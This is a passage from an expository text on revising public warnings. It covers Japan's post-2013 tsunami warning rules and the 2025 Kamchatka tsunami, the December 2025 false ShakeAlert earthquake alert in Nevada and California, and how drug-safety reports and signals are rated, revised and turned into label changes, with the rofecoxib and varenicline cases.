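### The rules since March 2013

When JMA introduced its new system on 7 March 2013, it kept the three-minute target but changed what it does in those three minutes and what it tells the public.

JMA staff now check the fast magnitude for saturation before they use it. One check estimates the moment magnitude directly from accelerometers, and it reaches 8.8 within 140 seconds on the 2011 recordings. Others use the strength of the long-period waves or the size of the area that shook hard. If a check suggests the magnitude may be too low, JMA sets that magnitude aside and bases the first warning on the largest earthquake it considers possible in that area.

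A warning of this kind describes the expected tsunami as "huge" or "high" instead of giving heights in metres, and the headline may compare it to the one in 2011. A figure such as "10 m" would suggest more precision than a worst-case assumption has, and would again encourage people to compare it with the height of their seawalls.

When JMA does give numbers, it now uses five height classes instead of eight and announces the upper limit of the class.

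| Estimated height | Height announced | Word used if the magnitude is uncertain | Type of alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1 m | 1 m | None | Tsunami Advisory |
| Over 1 to 3 m | 3 m | High | Tsunami Warning |
| Over 3 to 5 m | 5 m | Huge | Major Tsunami Warning |
| Over 5 to 10 m | 10 m | Huge | Major Tsunami Warning |
| Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Huge | Major Tsunami Warning |

The old classes separated 3 m from 4 m and 6 m from 8 m, but the estimates weren't precise enough to support those distinctions, and nobody would have acted differently because of them. Warnings give the upper limit of each class, so an estimate of 1.2 m is announced as "3 m". Anyone who compares announced heights with measured ones will therefore often see even a perfect forecast look more than twice as high as the actual wave.

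About 15 minutes after the earthquake, JMA replaces the words with numbers, using the moment magnitude and whatever the offshore instruments have recorded. To make this update reliable, it installed 80 seismometers that stay on scale in very strong shaking, added three buoys off the Tohoku coast, and wrote procedures for using the seabed sensors.

JMA now withholds small early wave heights. For the first wave, it announces only the arrival time and whether the sea rose or fell. While a Major Tsunami Warning is in force, it describes the highest wave so far as "currently observing" until that wave exceeds 1 m; under an ordinary Tsunami Warning, the cut-off is 0.2 m. The justification for withholding accurate measurements is that people would take them as a sign of how high the water will eventually get.

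The Japan Meteorological Agency says it starts with the worst case because a second warning may not reach people, for instance after a power cut, so the first must not be an underestimate. The USGS worries about aid organisations that miss a downgrade, but someone on a Japanese beach who misses an upgrade may still be in the tsunami's path. People lose only an afternoon by walking uphill unnecessarily, which justifies a very low alert threshold.

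### Objections from tsunami researchers

Some experts thought the new warnings would tell people too little. Koji Fujima of Japan's National Defence Academy asked Cyranoski how much use it was to learn within three minutes that a "huge wave" was coming if people couldn't tell whether it would top the local defences or where to go. Fujima wanted JMA to announce at once that a warning would follow three minutes after it finished measuring the earthquake. JMA would tell people too close to wait that the warning would not arrive in time.

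This is staged reporting, like PAGER's "pending" message. In 2011 it would have caused a delay of only a few minutes, when the large waves were still more than half an hour away. It would also have avoided the false reassurance of the 3 m forecast, provided that JMA changed its method too, since waiting alone doesn't correct saturation. Its weakness is that the places the waves reach first would get the least information.

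Fumihiko Imamura of Tohoku University, who helped draft the reform, supported leaving numbers out of warnings for the biggest earthquakes but described the broad approach as "like going back 20 years". He wanted JMA to go further and produce detailed maps of how far the water would reach, at a cost of about ¥1 billion, because the waves in March had swept people away even from some evacuation sites. A warning that describes only the worst case can prompt people to evacuate without showing them which shelters are high enough.

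Words can also be ambiguous. The expert panel's comments include a question about which of two Japanese phrases, roughly "huge tsunami" and "very large tsunami", meant the bigger one. JMA responded by using only two words and tying each to a fixed range of heights, though people still have to learn the scale before a warning is issued.

### Kamchatka, July 2025

The magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka on 30 July 2025, Japanese time, tested how well the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) revises a warning. It did not test the worst-case rule, because JMA based its first alert on a magnitude from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii and gave the expected height in metres. *2025年７月30日 ロシア、カムチャツカ半島東方沖の地震* (2025), JMA's official record of the event, lists the earthquake at 08:24, an advisory at 08:37 and a warning at 09:40. The advisory used a magnitude of 8.0 and forecast waves of up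 to 1 m. For the warning, which covered much of the Pacific coast, JMA switched to a magnitude of 8.7 and forecast waves of up to 3 m. JMA told The Japan Times that such a large magnitude revision is relatively rare.

JMA corrected itself 36 minutes before the first wave reached Hokkaido at 10:16. It had time because the earthquake was far away, and might not have after an earthquake off Japan's own coast.

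Adnkronos' *Tsunami, evacuation alert in Japan for almost 2 million people* (2025) cites the national fire agency's figure of more than 1.9 million people under evacuation notices, while a newspaper tally in Viet Nam News' *Japan Meteorological Agency downgraded all tsunami warnings to advisories* reached 2.77 million. The highest wave recorded by a Japanese gauge was 1.41 m, at Kuji in Iwate. One person died and 12 were injured. The death shows that evacuating carries its own risks. NewsX reports that a 58-year-old woman's car fell from a cliffside road in Mie Prefecture, and that local officials believed she was fleeing the tsunami.

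The upgrade was right by JMA's own scale, even though the waves were less than half the announced height. A wave of 1.41 m falls in the class from 1 to 3 m, so the original advisory would have been one class too low for Kuji. Two later warnings seem less accurate. JMA also forecast up to 3 m after earthquakes off northern Japan in December 2025 and April 2026. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2026) lists a maximum of 70 cm for the first, and the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on April 20* gives 80 cm for the second. Both heights fall in the advisory class, although gauges can miss the highest wave on a long coast. After three warnings of up to 3 m in nine months, with no recorded wave above 1.5 m, people could start to discount the forecast height. Researchers have studied this risk directly in other warning systems.

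Most people near the sea stayed put anyway. For *Behavioral decision-making processes in tsunami evacuation following the Kamchatka Peninsula earthquake*, Ohtomo and Kimura surveyed 1,155 adults who had been within 4 km of the coast in the warning areas. During the advisory, 23% evacuated. During the more serious warning, 17% did, while 41% deliberately stayed where they were and 41% did nothing. Some of those who did not evacuate during the warning may already have left or been on high ground, so not all of them failed to respond. Still, the upgrade did not produce a second, larger round of evacuations, and many of those who did nothing said they had thought it would probably be fine this time.

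The rule about small observations also had limited effect. A gauge at Hanasaki in Hokkaido measured about 30 cm at 10:30. This was above the 20 cm cut-off, so the figure was reported around the world while the forecast was still 3 m. The highest wave there, 78 cm, came more than four hours later.

Near the earthquake, the first estimate was dangerously low. JMA also sends tsunami bulletins to other countries around the northwest Pacific, and Nishimae (2025) lists the forecasts in *NWPTAC Responses to the Earthquake originated 29 July 2025*. For Severo-Kurilsk, a Russian port of about 2,000 people, the first bulletin came 20 minutes after the earthquake and forecast a wave of 0.3 to 1 m, due 13 minutes later. The second bulletin raised the forecast to 1 to 3 m and the third to 5 to 10 m, but they came 84 and 114 minutes after the earthquake. *The 2025 Kamchatka tsunami and the power of preparedness*,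 by Baker, Pronina and colleagues, describes waves of 5 m and flooding up to 200 m inland. The authorities evacuated the town, and early reports from Russia mentioned injuries but no deaths. Anyone relying on the bulletins alone would have had only the first, low forecast before the wave was due, and the worst-case rule is meant for this situation.

The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Tsunami Bulletin Number 001* (2025) and its successors each have a number and an issue time, and from the second onwards they mark each changed forecast "REVISION" and each new place "ADDITION". Readers could therefore find the changes without comparing versions line by line, even though the list of places grew from five to 45 in three bulletins.

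Lowering the alert took much longer than raising it. JMA reduced the last warnings to advisories at 20:45 that evening and lifted the last advisory at 16:30 the next day, 32 hours after the earthquake. From the morning of 1 August, Japanese gauges recorded tsunami waves that had crossed the Pacific and bounced back from South America, and JMA issued two more notices of slight changes in sea level.

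## The false earthquake alert of December 2025 in Nevada and California

Japan's tsunami forecasters have about three minutes to prepare a first warning, but an earthquake warning is useful only if it goes out within seconds. Computers therefore send it before anyone can check it. On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the automatic warning system that the USGS runs on the US West Coast, reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. People as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles from the supposed epicentre, received phone alerts telling them to drop, cover and hold on. No earthquake had happened, so the USGS had to withdraw the alert altogether.

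### How ShakeAlert works

An earthquake sends out fast, weak P-waves, followed by slower S-waves that do most of the damage. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) describes how ShakeAlert uses the time between them. Sensors near the epicentre detect the P-waves and send their readings to processing centres. Software there estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, then uses those estimates to forecast how hard the S-waves will shake each area. If the forecast shaking is strong enough, the centres send a message that phone systems and other services turn into alerts.

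All of this takes a few seconds, so the estimates rest on little evidence. For an earthquake in Los Angeles in August 2024, Cal OES's *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026) gives about four and a half seconds for detection and processing and one second for delivery. EPIC, one of the programs that estimate magnitude, uses only four seconds of P-wave data, according to *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*. Even a one-minute hold for expert review, far shorter than PAGER's, would make most of these warnings useless.

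The delivery channels have different alert thresholds. MyShake, a free phone app, sends alerts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more to places with a forecast of at least weak shaking. Wireless Emergency Alerts, the federal system that also carries child abduction notices, requires a magnitude of at least 5 and a forecast of at least light shaking.

According to an automatic summary from ShakeAlert (2025), the first message went out at 8:07 a.m. (the USGS's later announcement gives 8:06), based on data from five stations. It forecast moderate shaking in Carson City about seven seconds later, light shaking in Reno after 12 seconds, and weak shaking in Sacramento, 116 miles away. San Francisco is farther away, so most people there would have felt little or nothing even if the earthquake had been real. The summary, issued at 8:12, still listed the magnitude as 5.9, and its fields for the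 official catalogue's location and time were blank. It carried a disclaimer that the information was "provisional and subject to revision".

### Five wrong readings

The explanation for the false alert was also provisional. On the day, ShakeAlert's operations leader Robert de Groot said in KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* that at least four stations had detected ground motion. In KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*, Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismological Laboratory suggested that the cause might be local noise, for example from construction or a train. By 12 December, the likely explanation was a technical failure. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reported that a faulty power system at one Nevada station had played a part. Lux now said that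 the station had caused problems with data transmission and that ShakeAlert should have discarded the bad data.

The USGS gave a fuller account on 13 January 2026, though it still called the analysis preliminary. According to *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (USGS, 2026), the software misinterpreted data from five seismometers near the California–Nevada border. Three stations produced false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres had malfunctioned. The fourth had a faulty seismometer. The fifth was in a city and picked up local noise, which is common at urban stations but rarely strong enough to matter. ShakeAlert has safeguards against such signals, but they "proved insufficient".

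Requiring several stations to agree is a good defence against faults that occur independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each station gives a large false reading in one out of every 1,000 short periods. Five independent stations would all do so in the same period once in a million billion. But if one communications fault can corrupt three stations at once, only three separate faults have to coincide, and the odds rise a million times, to one in a billion. The USGS's description suggests that a single fault affected all three stations, though the agency does not say so outright.

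### Withdrawing the alert

News reports disagree about how quickly the USGS cancelled the alert. KION (2025) says it took several minutes, and FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* says roughly an hour. They probably differ because the withdrawal had two parts. The USGS deleted the earthquake from its website within minutes, but announced the cancellation on X at 8:45 a.m. according to SFist (2025), almost 40 minutes after the alert. The post cancelled the alerts, said there had been no earthquake, and promised more information about the cause. Berkeley's seismologists, who developed MyShake, posted their own statement at 9:55.

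After the USGS deleted the earthquake, its web page at first said only that "the requested event has been deleted", according to Phan (2025), *USGS confirms false 5.9 quake reported in Nevada*. Someone who had just taken cover could not tell from this whether the earthquake had never happened or the USGS had merely removed a faulty entry. A much clearer notice, which Carson Now reproduced, later said that ShakeAlert had released an incorrect alert, that "the event did not occur", and that the USGS was looking for the cause. The USGS also sends "delete" emails to subscribers when it removes an erroneous earthquake, according to its *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*.

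Many people who got the alert may never have received a correction. According to the USGS's January account, the alert went out through Wireless Emergency Alerts, MyShake and phone operating systems, but the account doesn't mention a cancellation sent through any of them. Lin reported in *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in California, Nevada* that the earthquake disappeared from the MyShake app, but users would have had to open the app to notice. Lin added that it wasn't immediately clear how many phones had received the alert. Without that number, the USGS couldn't work out how many people the correction had missed. At least one television station had already reported on the earthquake.

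The USGS did send recipients a cancellation after an earlier false alert, in May 2020. A mislocated test message had triggered an alert in Ridgecrest, California, where strong earthquakes had struck ten months before. Insurance Journal's *California Earthquake False Alarm Offers a Lesson for Crisis Communicators* (2023) quotes the follow-up: "USGS ShakeAlert message cancelled. Investigating. If you protected yourself, well done." *Public perceptions of U.S. earthquake early warning post-alert messages* (Sutton, Wood and colleagues, 2023) found that residents mainly wanted an explicit statement about their safety. The 2025 post came closer to this by stating plainly that there had been no earthquake, but it helped only people who saw it. McBride, Bostrom and colleagues had also prepared a decision tree and message templates for ShakeAlert follow-ups.

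### Questions from Congress

Five California members of the House of Representatives wrote to the director of the USGS on 10 December (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). They asked why several stations had reported shaking that never happened, and what checks ShakeAlert makes on abnormal readings before it alerts the public. They also asked how the USGS was working with state and local emergency officials, and what criteria determine whether the public gets an alert.

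By then, the cause was politically disputed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the false alert put "a spotlight" on the federal government's funding cuts and layoffs. The Interior Department, which oversees the USGS, replied that the cause was "purely technical" and called Newsom's remark deeply irresponsible. The USGS's January account describes technical faults but doesn't explain why the communications and the seismometer failed, so it neither supports nor rules out a connection with the cuts.

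The January account covers the question about the stations in detail and the question about safeguards in part. It doesn't cover coordination with local officials or the criteria for alerts. The USGS said it was working on changes to how the software recognises and processes false triggers, but gave no completion date.

In the meantime, operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations from ShakeAlert. This reduces the risk of another false alert, but it also leaves less data about real earthquakes in Nevada. Sparse data can cause large errors. In 2021 ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 6 earthquake at Truckee, near Lake Tahoe, when the actual magnitude was 4.7. The alert overstated the energy released by a factor of about 90, partly because Truckee was at the edge of the sensor network. Tighter quality standards have also blocked reports of real earthquakes, according to USGS guidance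 on deleted earthquakes.

### Why real earthquakes also produce false alarms

Even when every station works, ShakeAlert sends many alerts to people who feel no damaging shaking. In the ideal system that Minson and colleagues simulated, the only errors come from local variation in shaking:

log(actual shaking) = log(forecast shaking) + random error

The random error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of log 2, so the actual shaking is between half and twice the forecast about two-thirds of the time. The researchers applied this error to 10 million simulated earthquakes at random locations, and to a simulated 480,000-year earthquake history for four Californian cities. The proportions of correct, false and missed alerts were similar in all of them.

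An alert threshold set at the damage level misses most damaging earthquakes because smaller earthquakes are so common. Earthquakes one unit of magnitude lower are ten times as common but shake half as hard. Many earthquakes are therefore forecast to shake just below the damage level, and some of them shake harder than expected and cause damage.

To compare thresholds, let h be the share of damaging earthquakes that come with an alert, q the share of alerts that are correct, and r the cost of the damage divided by the cost of acting. The study's cost formula then simplifies to:

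share of losses avoided = h × (1 − 1/(qr))

Minson and colleagues give the example of a printing business whose presses jam in an earthquake, causing $1,000 in damage, while an orderly shutdown costs $200. Here r is 5, so even perfect warnings would save only 80% of the losses. For someone who only has to get under a desk, r might be 100. The table applies the formula to both cases, assuming that damage starts when ground acceleration reaches 20% of gravity.

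| Act when the chance of damage is at least | Forecast shaking (% of gravity) | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Losses avoided, r = 5 | Losses avoided, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48.6 | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 20 | 28% | 31% | 20% | 28% |
| 10% | 8.2 | 73% | 70% | 24% | 71% |
| 5% | 6.4 | 84% | 79% | 4% | 80% |

Of these four thresholds, 10% is best for the printer and 5% is best for the person with the desk, which fits the C/L rule. At 5%, unnecessary shutdowns would cancel almost all of the printer's savings. A low threshold is reasonable for a public alert because most recipients can protect themselves easily.

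In *How low should we alert?*, Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom (2022) reached a similar conclusion using shaking maps of 143 past earthquakes. They call an alert "precautionary" if the recipient experiences less shaking than the target level. With their best thresholds, most precautionary alerts went to areas where people would probably still feel some shaking.

The percentages from Minson and colleagues are a best case, because a real system also has to estimate the earthquake's size and position, which adds further errors. For a magnitude 6 earthquake 20 km away, they calculate that an error of half a unit of magnitude in either direction can put the forecast anywhere from under 4% of gravity to over 10%.

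### Expected false alarms and faults

A real earthquake of magnitude 5.6 near Willits in Northern California on 24 June 2026 is an example of the expected kind of over-alerting. ShakeAlert (2026) sent its first message 5.5 seconds after the earthquake began, estimating a magnitude of 5.7. The estimate rose to 6.1 and ended at 5.8. More than a million people received alerts, according to the California Governor's Office (2026). *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026) reported that some were more than 180 miles from the epicentre. Yet the earthquake caused only mild shaking, with no immediate reports of major damage, according to Rodriguez and Weber in *Rural area in Northern California jolted by its biggest quake since 1940*.

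Someone in Reno in June may have had much the same experience as someone in San Francisco in December, with a buzzing phone and no noticeable shaking. But the June alerts were a predictable result of a low threshold and there was nothing to withdraw, while the December alert was a fault. Minson and colleagues treat alerts about non-existent earthquakes as technical glitches and exclude them from their calculations, so their argument for tolerating false alarms doesn't cover the December alert.

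The remedies also differ. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of June alerts, but the system would have missed damaging earthquakes more often. It would not have been a good way to prevent the December alert, because a threshold high enough to block a false magnitude 5.9 would also block real earthquakes of that size. Preventing such faults requires better checks on both data and tests. Besides the misplaced test message of 2020, MyShake woke users at 3:19 a.m. in 2023 with a drill meant for 10:19 a.m., because someone had scheduled it in the wrong time zone.

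Counting alerts for nonexistent earthquakes together with alerts for harmless shaking would hide how well ShakeAlert works. MyShake's developers report more than 170 real alerts since 2019, so alerts for nonexistent earthquakes are rare, while alerts for harmless shaking are common by design. False alerts are also harder to count because the USGS deleted this event, so anyone who searches its earthquake catalogue for them will not find it. ShakeAlert's automatic summary preserves the original estimate, and the AI Incident Database lists the false alert as *Incident 1303*.

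The USGS and the Nevada Seismological Laboratory are planning to extend ShakeAlert to Nevada and will ask Congress for construction money for the 2028 fiscal year, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026). More stations would improve estimates for real earthquakes there and provide more readings to compare, but would also add equipment to maintain. In California, about 30% of the stations that Cal OES funds need maintenance in an average month, from software updates to replacing severed cables.

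## Drug safety: from single reports to warnings that are changed

Seismologists could tell within minutes of ShakeAlert's false alarm that there had been no earthquake, but drug regulators rarely get an answer that quickly. When a doctor reports that a patient on a new painkiller had a heart attack, the heart attack is usually certain, but it may take years to find out whether the painkiller contributed to it. The rating of a single report can change within days, as more information about the patient arrives. A warning about the drug depends on many reports and on trials, and regulators have sometimes taken most of a decade to correct such a warning.

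### What makes a report serious

The rules for single reports come largely from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) applies the current standard for drugs already on sale, EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026. An adverse event is serious if it meets at least one of six criteria:

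- it results in death
- it is life-threatening
- it requires a hospital stay or prolongs one
- it results in persistent or significant disability
- it is a birth defect
- it is another important medical event that might endanger the patient or need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes

"Life-threatening" means that the patient was at risk of dying at the time of the event. An event that might have killed the patient if it had been worse doesn't qualify. The first five criteria are therefore about what happened to the patient, and only the last leaves much room for judging what could have happened.

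Drug safety reporting distinguishes an event's seriousness from its severity. *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guideline on Clinical Safety Data Management*, an older ICH guideline that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in 1995, defines severity as the intensity of an event. A severe headache is intense but usually of minor medical significance, whereas even a mild heart attack is serious if it puts the patient in hospital. The duty to report depends on seriousness, which makes first ratings more consistent because two people who disagree about how bad a reaction was can still check whether the patient was admitted.

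Companies must send an expedited report as soon as possible, and no later than 15 calendar days after they learn of the case. In the EU this deadline applies to all serious suspected reactions, while the 1995 guideline applies it to reactions that are both serious and unexpected. A reaction is unexpected if the product information doesn't mention it or describes something milder. A company that is unsure whether a reaction is expected must treat it as unexpected.

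The 15 days start when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has four pieces of information: an adverse event, a suspect drug, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. A message that "twenty patients" fell ill isn't yet a case, and a social media username doesn't prove that a patient exists. The company doesn't need a diagnosis or proof of cause. An event that a doctor or patient reports unprompted counts as a suspected reaction even if they don't say whether they blame the drug.

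Clinical trials have a faster, two-stage procedure for unexpected reactions that are fatal or life-threatening. The company must notify regulators within seven days and send as complete a report as possible within another eight days.

### How a case changes after the first report

The company may learn later that the patient died, recovered without going to hospital, or never took the drug. Each kind of change has its own procedure.

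| What happened | What the company sends | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New information makes a non-serious case serious | Follow-up report | 15 days from receiving the information |
| New information makes a serious case non-serious | Follow-up report | 15 days, then the slower timetable for non-serious cases |
| The company corrects its own coding or assessment | Amendment | No new 15-day period |
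| The whole case was wrong or a duplicate | Nullification | Not applicable |

The rule for downgrades, from an earlier version of EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*, sets the same deadline for reporting them as for upgrades. Without it, a company could leave a mistaken "serious" rating in the database for months, and everyone who analysed the data in the meantime would count the case as serious.

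The same guideline limits who can downgrade a case. If a patient calls a reaction serious, the company can't change the rating to non-serious just because it disagrees. A doctor's doubts also aren't grounds for reclassifying a patient's suspected reaction as an unrelated event. The report includes both opinions. *Adverse Event Reporting*, British guidance in the Clinical Trials Toolkit, similarly lets a trial's sponsor upgrade but not downgrade the investigator's judgement of whether a drug caused an event. The rules allow some over-alerting in single cases because the company has a financial interest in the lower rating.

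Every version of a case carries the same worldwide identifier. The ICH's technical guide for electronic reports (ICH, 2013) requires the sender of an amendment or nullification to use that identifier and give a reason in words. An amendment also keeps the date of the most recent information, so correcting only a code can't make the case look newly investigated. EMA's guideline adds that databases should record what data people enter or modify, with dates and sources.

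A nullification is a withdrawal in the sense used here. According to the training slides in EMA's *EV Reporting process for users*, it voids every version of the case and cannot be undone. If the case turns out to be real, the company has to resubmit it under new identifiers. When one organisation tries to nullify a case that another submitted, the system treats this as a request. EMA also publishes a monthly list of nullified reports so that companies and national regulators can correct their own copies. The USGS, by contrast, deleted the false Nevada earthquake from its catalogue.

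The system handles many revisions. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts 31.3 million reports in the EU's database, EudraVigilance, covering 17.9 million cases, or about 1.7 reports per case. But some revisions add no new information. Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* describes companies that created duplicates by downloading reports, tidying them and sending them back, which a senior regulator told them to stop doing.

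### Looking for patterns with a two-by-two table

A single report seldom shows that a drug caused the harm it describes. Regulators look for a safety signal, which is unconfirmed evidence that a drug may cause a harm. They can't calculate how often the harm occurs from the reports alone, because the reports leave out people who took the drug and had no problem. Instead, they check for disproportionality, which means that a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

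Suppose a database contains 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern a new drug. The numbers are invented.

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 20 | b = 980 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 98,000 |

The reporting odds ratio compares the two rows:

reporting odds ratio = (a/b) / (c/d) = (20/980) / (1,000/98,000) = 2.0

The odds that a report concerns liver injury are twice as high for the new drug as for the others. The usual 95% interval around this ratio is

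exp[ln(2.0) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)] = 1.3 to 3.1

Most of the uncertainty comes from the smallest count, here the 20 reports of liver injury. EMA's routine screening flags a drug and a reaction when the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least three or five cases, depending on the drug. The example would be flagged, but that wouldn't mean the drug doubles the risk of liver injury. The ratio describes what people report, which can change for several reasons while the drug's effects stay the same.

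| Change to the example | Reporting odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.3–3.1 |
| A news story prompts 20 more reports of liver injury with the new drug | 4.0 | 2.9–5.5 |
| Ten of the original 20 reports turn out to be duplicates | 1.0 | 0.5–1.9 |
| Another drug brings in 1,000 more reports of liver injury | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 |

Publicity is the most troublesome of these for anyone who issues early warnings. Once a regulator announces that it is investigating liver injury, doctors start reporting cases they would otherwise have ignored, and the ratio rises. The interval also narrows relative to the estimate, so the link looks more certain as well as stronger. An analyst can guard against this by repeating the calculation with only the reports from before the announcement.

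Duplicate reports arise easily. A patient and a doctor may both report the same reaction, or one doctor may tell both the company and the regulator. Several companies may report a case from the same journal article. In 2025, EMA assessed 202,820 pairs of suspected duplicates and created 106,666 "master" reports by merging duplicates.

The last row of the table shows masking, in which a large number of reports about one product hides a signal for another. The vast number of COVID-19 vaccine reports made this a practical concern, and an EU working group has assessed its effect.

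Under-reporting is common but doesn't always matter. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. If doctors fail to report every reaction to a drug equally often, a and b shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. But the ratio falls if they fail to report one reaction more often than the drug's others. If doctors attribute half the liver injuries in the example to alcohol and don't report them, a falls from 20 to 10 and the signal disappears.

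### From a signal to a new label

When a pattern is flagged at EMA, staff first look at the individual cases and other evidence to decide whether it justifies further analysis, a step called validation. A national expert responsible for the drug then decides whether to confirm the signal. Confirmed signals go to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which sets priorities, assesses the evidence, asks companies for more data if necessary, and recommends what to do.

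Most patterns don't progress beyond the early stages of review. EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025, of which 68% came from screening the database and 27% from the scientific literature.

| Result of EMA's review in 2025 | Potential signals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without validation | 894 | 74% |
| Kept under observation | 99 | 8% |
| Still under review | 175 | 15% |
| Assessed by PRAC | 33 | 3% |

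National regulators contributed another 27 signals, so PRAC assessed 60. By the end of the year, 26 of them (43%) had led to a recommendation to change the product information, 12 (20%) to no more than routine monitoring, and one to a full review of the product. The other 21 were still open. If EMA's own 33 signals led to recommended label changes at the same rate as the rest, a little over 1% of the patterns its staff reviewed had led to one by December. Over the previous decade, the share of assessed signals that led to such a recommendation by the end of the year ranged from 25% in 2022 to 49% in 2021.

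The share is higher among signals that regulators have finished assessing. Of the 39 that PRAC resolved in 2025, two-thirds led to a label change. In *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals identified from the US Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Reporting System, 2008–19* (2022), Dhodapkar, Shi and colleagues followed 603 potential signals that the FDA had published. The FDA had resolved 413, and 78% of those had led to regulatory action, nearly always a label change.

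A label change doesn't prove that the signal was correct. Dhodapkar and colleagues looked for independent research on a sample of the signals and found that it supported fewer than a third of the FDA's actions. A regulator may reasonably add a line to a label on weak evidence, since doing so has little downside. A label change also doesn't mean that the harm was grave. PRAC's 2025 list includes both eyelash growth with a cancer drug and hospital admissions among patients over 65 after a chikungunya vaccine.

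Companies were a poor source of new signals. In February 2018, the EU began a pilot in which companies monitored EudraVigilance for selected drugs. By December 2025, regulators had received 61 separate signal notifications from companies, judged 13 valid and confirmed one. New rules ended the pilot in 2025.

### Announcing a review before it ends

The FDA often makes a possible risk public before it knows whether the risk is real. In 2007 it began publishing "early communications" about ongoing safety reviews, which it later merged into its Drug Safety Communications. A law passed that year also requires it to post a quarterly list of new potential signals from its database. The FDA tells readers that listing a drug doesn't mean it has concluded that the drug causes the problem.

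Early announcements let doctors watch for a reaction and let patients weigh the uncertainty. They also create publicity, which affects later reports as described above. The FDA can call a review preliminary, but a frightened patient may still stop treatment at once. Whether an early announcement does more good than harm depends on whether the harm from the drug is real and how long it takes to collect better evidence. That time varied greatly in the cases below.

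### Rofecoxib: a warning that came too late

Merck began selling the arthritis painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in the United States in May 1999. It was meant to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000) tested this in the VIGOR trial, which gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either rofecoxib or an older drug, naproxen. Rofecoxib halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but 20 people taking it had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. The published paper left out three of the 20, which led the journal to issue an expression of concern in 2005.

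The groups were almost the same size, so the heart attack rate was about five times as high with rofecoxib. Because there were so few events, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 15. The size of the difference was very uncertain, but chance was unlikely to explain all of it.

Merck argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, as aspirin does, and that rofecoxib had not caused any. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't settle this. But naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain the whole difference, far more than aspirin does. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, pooled other studies and estimated naproxen's protective effect at about 14%. On that estimate, the naproxen group would have had about 4.7 heart attacks (4/0.86) without the protection, and the rate in the rofecoxib group would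 still have been more than four times as high.

Jüni and colleagues also combined the trials one at a time, in the order they finished. By the end of 2000, the combined results already showed about 2.3 times as many heart attacks with rofecoxib as with the comparison treatments, with an interval of 1.2 to 4.3. They concluded that Merck should have taken the drug off the market several years earlier. Merck's scientists disputed the analysis, partly because it mixed trials with different comparison drugs.

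The FDA added the VIGOR results to the label in April 2002, but without a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label. A trial finally settled the question, though Merck had started it to see whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) report that 46 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, compared with 26 on placebo. That was about one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. Merck took rofecoxib off the market on 30 September 2004, nearly four years after the VIGOR paper.

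Individual reports were unlikely to reveal this risk. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who sees one has little reason to suspect a painkiller. A drug that doubles the rate of a common illness can harm far more people than one that causes a rare and striking reaction, yet be harder to detect from individual reports.

### Varenicline: seven years with a boxed warning

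Varenicline, a pill that helps people stop smoking, had the opposite problem. It went on sale in the United States in 2006. In November 2007 the FDA announced it was reviewing reports of suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour among people taking it. The agency strengthened its advice in February 2008 and required a boxed warning on 1 July 2009.

These reactions were striking enough for doctors and patients to report, but hard to interpret. Smokers have higher rates of depression and suicide than other people, and giving up nicotine can itself cause low mood and agitation. The early trials had mostly excluded people with serious psychiatric illness, so they couldn't show how such people would react to the drug.

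In 2011 the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US charity, described a batch of reports that Pfizer, the manufacturer, had wrongly included in periodic summaries instead of sending as individual expedited reports. They included 150 completed suicides, some of them years old. So the FDA was missing relevant reports when it decided on the boxed warning, even as publicity was encouraging people to send more.

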